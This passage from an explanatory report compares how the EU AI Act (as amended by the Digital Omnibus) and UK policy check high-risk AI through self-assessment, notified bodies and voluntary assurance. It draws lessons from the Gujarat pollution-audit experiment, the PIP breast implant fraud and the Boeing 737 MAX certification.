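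Under Article 43(3), the boiler maker must follow the assessment procedure in the EU's existing law on gas appliances, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. For boilers made in series, a notified body examines the design, and the maker then chooses among several ways of checking production. The maker does not need to register the AI system in the EU database, because that duty covers only the uses in Annex III.

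Jacobs and colleagues tabulated all the assessment procedures available for such products and marked which ones each product category could use. Most product laws draw on a common EU set of eight modules, lettered A to H, which range from the manufacturer's own control of production to a notified body's approval of the manufacturer's whole quality system. The table also covers variants of the modules and the special procedures for medical devices.

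They found that several modules, including B (examination of a sample design), F (checking of products) and G (checking of a single unit), contain no compulsory audit of quality management. This is a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary machinery. An inspector who examines one metal valve learns a good deal about the next thousand, but an AI system may keep learning after sale, or behave in ways nobody could predict from examining it. The assessor therefore needs to know how the company notices and handles changes in behaviour, and has to return to check that it does.

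The study analysed both the unamended Act and the Commission's draft of the Omnibus. The draft would have added the missing audit, but it would also have deleted the passage that required assessors to examine the AI system's documentation and allowed them to run tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessors could then have approved a company's procedures without examining the AI. The final Digital Omnibus avoids this by keeping the rules on documentation and testing. It also requires an assessment of quality management, followed by surveillance.

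Manufacturers can still assess some AI in products themselves. Several product laws, including the one on toys, let manufacturers skip third-party assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, if the manufacturer also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A toy company that meets both conditions could assess an AI safety component itself. Jacobs and colleagues rejected a literal reading of the old Act, under which such products might not have been high-risk because nothing strictly obliged the manufacturer to use a third party. The new wording supports them, since it sets conditions for high-risk products that use this option.

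### AI components that escape the high-risk class

Jacobs and colleagues found another gap that remains. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if its host product needs a third-party assessment. Legislators mostly decided which products need one before they were thinking about AI, based on the dangers of versions without it. Adding AI may make a product more dangerous, but usually doesn't change its class. If the product doesn't need a third-party assessment, its AI component is exempt from both the Act's high-risk requirements and the conformity assessment.

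The study's most serious example is custom-made medical devices. Software made to order for a patient can belong to the highest risk class for medical devices if doctors use it for decisions that could cause death. Yet the EU's medical devices law exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment, except for implants in the highest class, and this exemption also keeps any AI in the exempt devices out of the AI Act's high-risk class. The researchers thought legislators had probably not intended this. The 2026 changes to Article 6 leave the problem in place and narrow the AI Act's high-risk class a little further, by excluding products that need a third-party check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

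Jacobs and his co-authors work for an organisation that accredits assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, although they write that the views are their own. Their main findings about the gaps come from the wording of the laws, which other lawyers can check. The study does not show how many dangerous products pass through the gaps.

### The different route for machinery

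Article 43(3) originally covered machinery. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, to which Article 43 does not apply. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's law on machine safety. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

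The Machinery Regulation already partly covers AI that would otherwise escape an outside check, by requiring a third party to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, a manufacturer cannot avoid this assessment by following harmonised standards. For example, a system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes close needs an outside assessment if it fits the description, even if an ordinary version of the machine would not. The rule does not cover AI safety components without self-evolving behaviour. The researchers mention similar arrangements for medical devices but found nothing comparable in most of the other product laws.

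The move may also have preserved the gap in quality audits for machinery. The Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers have a sample design examined or a single unit checked, and neither procedure requires a quality management audit. The new audit requirement is in Article 43(3), which no longer covers machines. The Commission must write the AI Act's quality management duties into the requirements for machinery, but the Omnibus does not change the procedures assessors use to check them.

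### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

A provider can also conclude that its system does not belong in the high-risk class even though Annex III lists its use. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something that a person has already done.
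- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their likely performance at work. The tool that ranks job applicants does this, so it stays high-risk. A simpler tool that copies qualifications from CVs into a standard form, without scoring anyone, could probably qualify for the exemption as a narrow procedural task.

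The provider makes this judgement itself. Before sale, it must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database. National authorities can request the documentation. The Digital Omnibus kept both duties but shortened the database entry. The provider no longer has to include a short summary of its grounds or list the countries where it offers the system. It must still give its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition in Article 6(3) that it relies on.

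The legislators described this as a more proportionate burden that would not weaken protection. It will save companies little work, because they must still write down their reasoning, and outsiders lose more than companies gain. A trade union could find out from the database that a company considers its recruitment tool merely "preparatory", but it could no longer read why. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control are in a section that the public cannot see.

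If a market surveillance authority thinks a provider has wrongly claimed the exemption, it can evaluate the system and require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine the provider for misclassifying the system to avoid those rules. But the authority first has to notice the problem, and the shorter entry gives it and the public less information.

### What authorities can do after sale

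Most listed systems reach the market without an outside check, so the Act relies heavily on enforcement afterwards. National market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation and order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Providers must monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The hiring tool's maker may therefore have to report unlawful discrimination even if nobody was physically hurt.

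A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and, if the decision relied on a high-risk system, may be entitled to an explanation from the employer. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the provider's documentation when they need it for their work. Under the 2026 amendments, they must request it through the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the company if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

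The AI Office takes over this supervision for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises in the EU, order access to AI systems, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help it. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including any penalties, while protecting confidential information. These powers are much stronger than those of the UK's AI Security Institute, but the AI Office normally uses them after a system is on sale.

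The maximum fine for breaking most of the duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the law. For giving the authorities misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. For large companies, the limit is the higher figure. The lower figure already applied to small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown that category.

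The change can greatly weaken deterrence. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for most breaches falls from €15 million to €3 million. If it could save €400,000 by skimping on its assessment, as in the earlier example, the chance of getting caught needed to deter it would rise from about 2.7% to about 13% (€400,000 ÷ €3 million). Authorities can also order a recall, which may cost the company more than the fine. But the Act sets no minimum number of inspections, so the chance of getting caught will depend heavily on how many staff each country employs.

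### Why the rules start in 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products. Those dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so neither supporters nor critics of the Act's self-assessment can point to results yet.

When the European Commission argued for the amendments in 2025, it cited a lack of harmonised standards and delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. The legislators accepted this and thought enforcing the original dates would raise costs too much, because companies would have had to comply without the standards and guidance they needed.

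The shortage of assessors affects even products that have used notified bodies for years. Member states designate each body for particular kinds of AI, using a list of codes introduced by the Omnibus. A body might be competent to assess biometric systems that process images but not those that process sound. Notified bodies that already assess other regulated products can temporarily examine the AI in them if they meet conditions such as having suitable expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect.

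Many existing systems will also remain outside the rules after those dates. If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid a conformity assessment for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

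### The Commission's reasons and its critics

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission argued that thorough internal checks before sale, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, were a reasonable solution for the early phase of regulation, because AI was changing quickly and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to accumulate. Recital 125 of the final Act limits outside assessment of the listed uses "at least in an initial phase", because existing certifiers have experience of product safety and these uses involve different kinds of risk. For AI in products, the Commission mainly wanted to spare manufacturers a duplicate assessment.

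Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected the real rule-making to take place in the standards organisations, which are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. They pointed out that once standards existed, even providers of biometric systems could do without a notified body. They also complained that people affected by AI could not take a case to the authorities. Article 85 of the final Act partly addresses this by allowing complaints, but the role of standards remains much as they described it. In 2025 the European Ombudsman opened a case on how the Commission ensures that AI standards are prepared transparently and inclusively.

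Smuha and Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2024) that the adopted Act delegates critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or means of redress. The objection is particularly strong for fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how quickly a boiler must shut off the gas. But how much unequal treatment of job applicants is acceptable is a legal and political question, and a company that sells a hiring tool has no special authority to answer it.

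Requiring a notified body to assess every high-risk system would not satisfy all the critics. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also objected that notified bodies are private organisations under contract to the companies they assess. Such a requirement would probably not have been feasible in 2026 either, given the delays in designating notified bodies.

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can move any of the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the notified-body procedure without a new act of parliament, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. It must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity requirement is somewhat circular, because assessors gain experience by assessing systems and the Act currently gives them few to assess. The shortage of capacity explains why the Commission did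 not require outside assessment, but it does not explain why the people who built a system may also check it, or why the public cannot read a summary of what they found.

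## How does the United Kingdom combine self-assessment with outside assurance?

The UK has no general AI law, so the maker of the hiring tool could start selling it in Britain without a conformity assessment, a declaration or an entry in a database. Instead, regulators apply the laws they already enforce. The data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, covers the use of personal data. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks' use of AI along with the rest of their business. A 2023 government white paper gave regulators five common principles, including fairness and transparency, but did not make them law.

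Most of these laws set out what a company must achieve or avoid, and leave the company to check whether it has complied. The government is also trying to build up a market in which companies voluntarily pay outsiders to check their AI.

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists £3.6 million to improve regulators' AI skills and another £8.9 million for innovative regulatory projects. Regulators must also publish plans for enabling safe AI innovation and report on them each year. These annual reports may not show how often a regulator checked a company's own assessment.

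*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates the regulators. It also criticised how powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

### Data protection: the user assesses itself

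Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. One of the law's examples is evaluating people automatically and basing significant decisions on the result, so automatically ranking job applicants almost certainly qualifies.

The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data. For the hiring tool, that is usually the employer, not the maker. The employer must describe what the tool does with applicants' data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. It must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. But the employer depends on the maker for much of the information, such as how the rankings were tested.

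The regulator does not normally see the assessment. The employer must consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain after all the planned precautions. The regulator then has eight weeks to give advice, and can take six more in complex cases. This wait gives the employer a reason to rate the remaining risk as moderate, because it can then start using the tool immediately.

If the regulator finds that an assessment is missing or inadequate, it can order the organisation to stop using the data or fine it up to the higher of £8.7 million and 2% of worldwide turnover. In practice it may accept a better assessment instead. In 2023 Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat. More than five months after the chatbot became available to all users, the regulator issued a preliminary notice provisionally finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly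 to children. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case without a fine.

A court can also reject an assessment. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, to South Wales Police's trials of live face recognition. The court found the police's impact assessment deficient because they had wrongly assumed that the trials did not infringe the right to privacy. The police had also breached the equality duty that applies to public bodies by never checking, themselves or through an independent party, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. So a public body may need outside verification to meet its legal duties even though no AI law requires it. Private employers must not discriminate either, but the equality duty does not generally apply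 to them.

### Medical devices: an outsider approves some products

The United Kingdom regulates medical devices more strictly. DSIT reports that AI now assists with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans. Software that helps diagnose disease is generally a medical device, and its manufacturer must assign it a risk class before selling it.

For the lowest class of medical device, the manufacturer usually declares compliance itself. For higher classes, it needs a certificate from an approved body. Like the EU's notified bodies, approved bodies are usually private companies that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) designates and supervises them and can act against unsafe devices after sale, but it does not normally approve each device. Britain also accepts many devices that have EU certification.

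Self-assessment has a large role even here. The 2002 British regulations follow an older EU law that put much medical software in the lowest class. The MHRA announced plans to move much of that software into higher classes. It also runs a trial scheme, AI Airlock, which now includes AI assistants that take notes for doctors or suggest diagnoses.

The employer and the manufacturer of a higher-class device both start by assessing their own systems, but the manufacturer cannot sell the device until an outsider agrees with its assessment.

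### The 2025 roadmap

For most other AI, outside checks are voluntary. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan to improve them. According to the roadmap, buyers of assurance can't easily judge its quality. Some assessors hold certificates of competence, but none of these came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report, which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

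The government considered three ways to raise quality.

*Certifying or registering individuals* would require the person who audits the hiring tool to prove their skills and follow professional rules. The UK Cyber Security Council already does something similar for security specialists. BCS, the chartered professional body for IT, called for a register of AI assurance professionals.

*Certifying assurance processes* would put a quality mark on a method, such as a bias audit. This could make audits more consistent, but the government worried about cost and delay. Certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the price. Assurance firms also combine methods to suit each client. A quality mark might lead people to think that experts agree on the best method when they don't.

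The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) would accredit assurance firms. The government thought the firms' services varied too much for one set of requirements, and it found few standards that UKAS could accredit them against.

The government chose to work through individual assessors for the near term, mainly because it considered the market too immature for the other two routes. The same objection partly applies to this route. The government admitted that setting up a regulated profession immediately might be premature, since nobody had agreed what skills an AI assessor needs. Work on a profession can still begin with a code of ethics and a list of skills before technical standards are ready. But until they are, even a well-trained auditor will often lack a definite standard to check against.

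The roadmap excludes certification of AI products, so the hiring tool would have no official certificate even if a registered auditor from an accredited firm examined it using a certified method. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

### How big is the market?

The roadmap gives two counts of assurance companies, "over 524 companies" in the foreword and an estimated 161 UK-based firms in the introduction, and does not explain the difference. The larger figure probably covers every company that sells AI assurance products or services, including consultancies and AI developers with other main businesses, while the smaller one uses a narrower definition. Groves and colleagues also put the number at more than 500, but say that only around 80 of these specialise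 in AI assurance. The roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market, so 524 is a poor guide to how many independent assessors a company could hire.

The government estimated that the AI assurance market contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and provided about 12,500 jobs. It said this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the wider use of AI were removed. That would require growth of roughly 30% a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, attribute a similar forecast to the government's roadmap but give the date as 2030.

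### What the government has delivered

The roadmap promised a consortium to lay the groundwork for a profession. The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS chairs it with support from DSIT, and the technology trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) sets out three tasks for the consortium's first year, which runs until mid-2027.

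| Commitment | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consortium | Running since June, with BCS in the chair |
| Voluntary code of ethics | In preparation |
| Skills and competencies framework | In preparation |
| Map of the information that assessors need from clients | In preparation |
| £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund | Due to open in spring 2026, and apparently only now opening for applications |

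These entries come mainly from techUK's *One year on* (2026), the announcement of an event held on 28 September to review progress. The organisers planned to test the emerging skills framework against practitioners' experience and to discuss a route to professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors. They still listed the lack of an agreed skills framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems.

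The fund's status is less clear. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, listed it as active in July but mentioned no awards. A related project has moved faster. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to develop better ways of testing AI. Unlike a code of ethics, common measures would help buyers compare two assessors' results.

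The government's work on access to information may matter most for the quality of audits. Assessors told the government that clients often refuse them access to data, models or internal records. Some clients want to protect trade secrets, while others put delivery first. The government plans best-practice guidelines and says it will explore ways to put them into effect. Until they take effect, an assessor who is refused access can only negotiate, narrow the assessment or turn down the job.

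### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Certification of how companies manage AI has developed faster than other kinds of certification. A company can pay a certification body to audit its management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors look at, among other things, how the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, carries out internal audits and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

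UKAS is accrediting the certification bodies. Its staff check the bodies' competence and watch them carry out real audits. In September 2025, seven bodies, including BSI and LRQA, were close to completing the process, and twelve more had applications under way.

If the hiring tool's maker has an accredited certificate, an employer can infer that a competent outsider found a working management system that met the standard, but not that the auditor tested the tool's rankings or found them fair. The employer should also check the scope printed on the certificate, because it may cover only part of the maker's business.

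Several people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that the standard demands enough. One AI auditor said that for some requirements "I could comply by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Others found it so general that two assessors in the same industry might interpret it differently. Accreditation cannot fix this vagueness, though it can expose a careless certifier. Some interviewees still thought imperfect standards were better than none, because they get companies used to being assessed. Others feared that weak standards would turn assurance into a formality and discredit the profession.

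### Can a voluntary market hold companies to account?

The roadmap is mostly about the supply of assurance. It does not require anyone to buy assurance, which it presents mainly as a way to increase confidence in AI and help the economy grow. A company will therefore buy an audit when it expects the added confidence to be worth the fee.

*Going pro?*, a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, is useful evidence on whether companies will do so. The researchers interviewed only 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. Most had something to gain from higher demand, and several thought their own organisation should set the standards or certify the professionals. The researchers acknowledge these conflicts of interest.

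The interviewees named regulation and commercial pressure as the two main forces that could build the profession. They expected large buyers to want evidence that an AI system works and won't expose them to legal trouble. One interviewee at a multinational consulting firm had asked a supplier to go through certification. The process was hard work, but it allowed the supplier to sell to the firm's competitors too.

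Others doubted that this would be enough. Two saw too little reason for companies to adopt assurance without regulation and legal liability, and one wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027. Two said demand was stronger in well-regulated industries, with one naming banking, healthcare and manufacturing. This suggests that some seemingly voluntary demand comes from the law. A bank may buy an audit that no rule requires because it fears what its regulator will do if the system fails. Stricter enforcement of existing discrimination and data protection law might have a similar effect on employers who use hiring tools.

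Groves and colleagues cite evidence that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply, but techUK reports that demand exists and that investors, insurers and buyers increasingly ask for evidence of assurance. techUK gives no figures for this. Both could be right if there are many sellers but few that buyers trust. In that case, the consortium's work would help, at least with buyers who already want an audit.

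One interviewee defended the commercial route by citing Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let competitors use the design. The example also shows the limits of voluntary action. British law required seat belts in new cars from 1965 and made drivers wear them from 1983. Groves and colleagues also cite Volkswagen, which rigged its cars to pass emissions tests, and conclude that assurance must be backed by enforcement.

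The larger difficulty is that the people most at risk are often not the customers. An employer can ask to see an audit before buying the hiring tool and go elsewhere if the maker refuses, but a rejected applicant can do neither. The assessor also works under contract to the maker. Groves and colleagues would call this second-party assurance, because they reserve "third-party" for assessors who have no contract with the company they examine. By that definition, much of what the government calls third-party assurance is second-party.

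A voluntary assurance market can probably give buyers better information, especially powerful buyers that are themselves regulated. It gives the public much less, because a company with something to hide can decline to be assessed.

Government purchasing could create demand for outside assurance without a new law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the AI Security Institute help define the assurance needed for critical infrastructure, and that UKAS certify firms able to provide it. Public bodies would then have a list of certified suppliers. Compulsory audits would go further, but might favour the biggest firms. One interviewee in *Going pro?* thought the audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, had left most of that work to the four largest accounting firms.

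### The prospects for an AI bill

Parliamentary committees have pressed the government to replace some of this voluntary activity with legal duties. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the rules for advanced AI, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims and the lack of any power to halt a release.

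The government has not committed itself to an AI bill or set a timetable for one. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government emphasised the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that agreement on international principles should come first. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, which would include independent evaluation of AI risks. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) reported that the Business Secretary also opposed a dedicated law in December, arguing that Britain could lose access to advanced foreign models if it imposed restrictions alone.

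The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may introduce some new powers sooner. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes a clause the government proposed in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Burnham acknowledged that the bill would not fully address the wider problems of AI. Because the bill focuses on security, the maker of an ordinary hiring tool would probably still decide whether to have it examined by an outsider.

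## What happened when other industries relied on outside assessors?

Under both the EU's notified-body procedure and Britain's assurance market, a company picks and pays its assessor. Other industries have worked this way for decades, and researchers and courts have found out what can go wrong. Three cases are unusually well documented: an experiment on pollution auditors in India, a fraud by a French maker of breast implants, and the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, where many of the assessors were Boeing employees acting for the regulator.

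The implant and airliner cases became famous because people were hurt, so they can show how assessment fails but not how often. Only the Indian study measured how often assessment failed, and it was also the only one to test a remedy.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Pollution Control Board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that official inspections were not working and ordered that the plants most likely to pollute each hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the board.

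As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to have science or engineering degrees and to requalify every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for filing a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports signs that many audits were a sham. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

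The researchers and the board then tried a different system in an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, they put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
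| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Not routinely | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20%, unannounced |
| Does accuracy affect the fee? | No | Yes, in the second year |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers used these repeat checks to score each auditor. For each pollutant, they calculated:

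(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all the pollutants on one scale. For a water pollutant with a limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 203, a reading of 28 from the auditor and 191 from the college would give a score of (28 − 191) ÷ 203, or about −0.8. An honest auditor should average close to zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

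To see how auditors behaved under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of its plants near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for boiler dust, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. If plants had been controlling their dust to stay just within the law, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

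The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Auditors working under the reforms still reported suspiciously many dust readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the reformed system. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This matters for the British plan to build a profession of AI assessors, because Gujarat's auditors already had qualifications, certificates and rotation rules, and they still filed false reports while their clients chose and paid them.

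Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

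The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished offenders. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the electricity made up fewer than 10% of the board's responses when its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but over 70% when they found one at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour where the plant expected a regulator to read them and act. An honest AI audit does not create that expectation if it goes only to the company, or to a public body with no power to stop a release.

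About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the reforms did not noticeably change this either.

### Why nobody knows which reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, because the sample was too small to test each alone. They also doubted that the parts would work separately:

- If auditors get higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and still invent the readings.
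- If colleges repeat the measurements but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business.
- If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the sampling, auditors will skip the sampling.

The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from that of the other reforms because the bonus started a year later. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the previous year. This suggests that the bonus helped, but every reformed plant's auditor became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomly chosen comparison group. Anyone who proposes random assignment or pooled payment for AI audits can cite the experiment as evidence for the whole package, but not for either measure alone.

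The researchers tentatively estimated that the package cost $1,300 per plant, including the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution, and produced $7,300 in benefits. But it ran for only two years, and they warned that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors if it ran longer.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) supplied breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. EU law required a notified body to approve the implants, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland's job was to audit PIP's quality management system, examine the design of the implants and carry out surveillance once they were on sale.

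PIP submitted a design that specified medical-grade silicone but filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland did not test finished implants or check PIP's purchase records. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

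After PIP became insolvent, its certifier was the obvious party to sue for compensation. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

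In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left each country to decide when patients could sue them.

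The duty to act on evidence offered limited protection, because an assessor who announces every visit and never checks the accounts is unlikely to find any evidence. TÜV Rheinland could therefore do much of what the law required and still miss the substitution.

National courts then disagreed about the same certifier. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, though in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that patients can in principle sue a notified body. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon, France, had already held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018. In 2021, eleven years after the fraud came out, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland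 negligent, and other women's claims were still in progress. Legal liability may make certifiers more careful in the long run, but a threat this slow and uncertain probably has little effect on how thoroughly an auditor works on a given day.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from 2021, addressed several of these weaknesses. It required notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of devices. As a general rule, a lead auditor could not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National authorities also had to reassess the notified bodies, with help from experts from the Commission and other countries.

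Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. The stricter rules also reduced the number of notified bodies, and the remaining ones could not issue certificates fast enough. Partly for this reason, legislators in 2023 postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. The AI Act faced a similar shortage before its high-risk rules began to apply.

The PIP case shows what can happen when an assessor checks documents and procedures but never confirms that the product matches them. A dishonest AI company could likewise give its assessor one version of a hiring tool and sell another. A notified body's testing powers under the AI Act would help only if it tested the version employers use. The case is much less informative about honest companies, whose AI systems may cause harm in ways that neither they nor their assessors foresaw.

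### Boeing employees as the regulator's assessors

An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside the agency. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of manufacturers, and each had a regular contact at the agency.

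Between 2005 and 2009, the FAA began to authorise whole companies, and experienced ones could appoint their own representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. They acted for the FAA in judging whether a design met its rules, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and they dealt with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. This makes them a hybrid of self-assessment and assessment by a regulator. They resemble the internal compliance groups in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation more than private certifiers.

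The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing removed mention of it from the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

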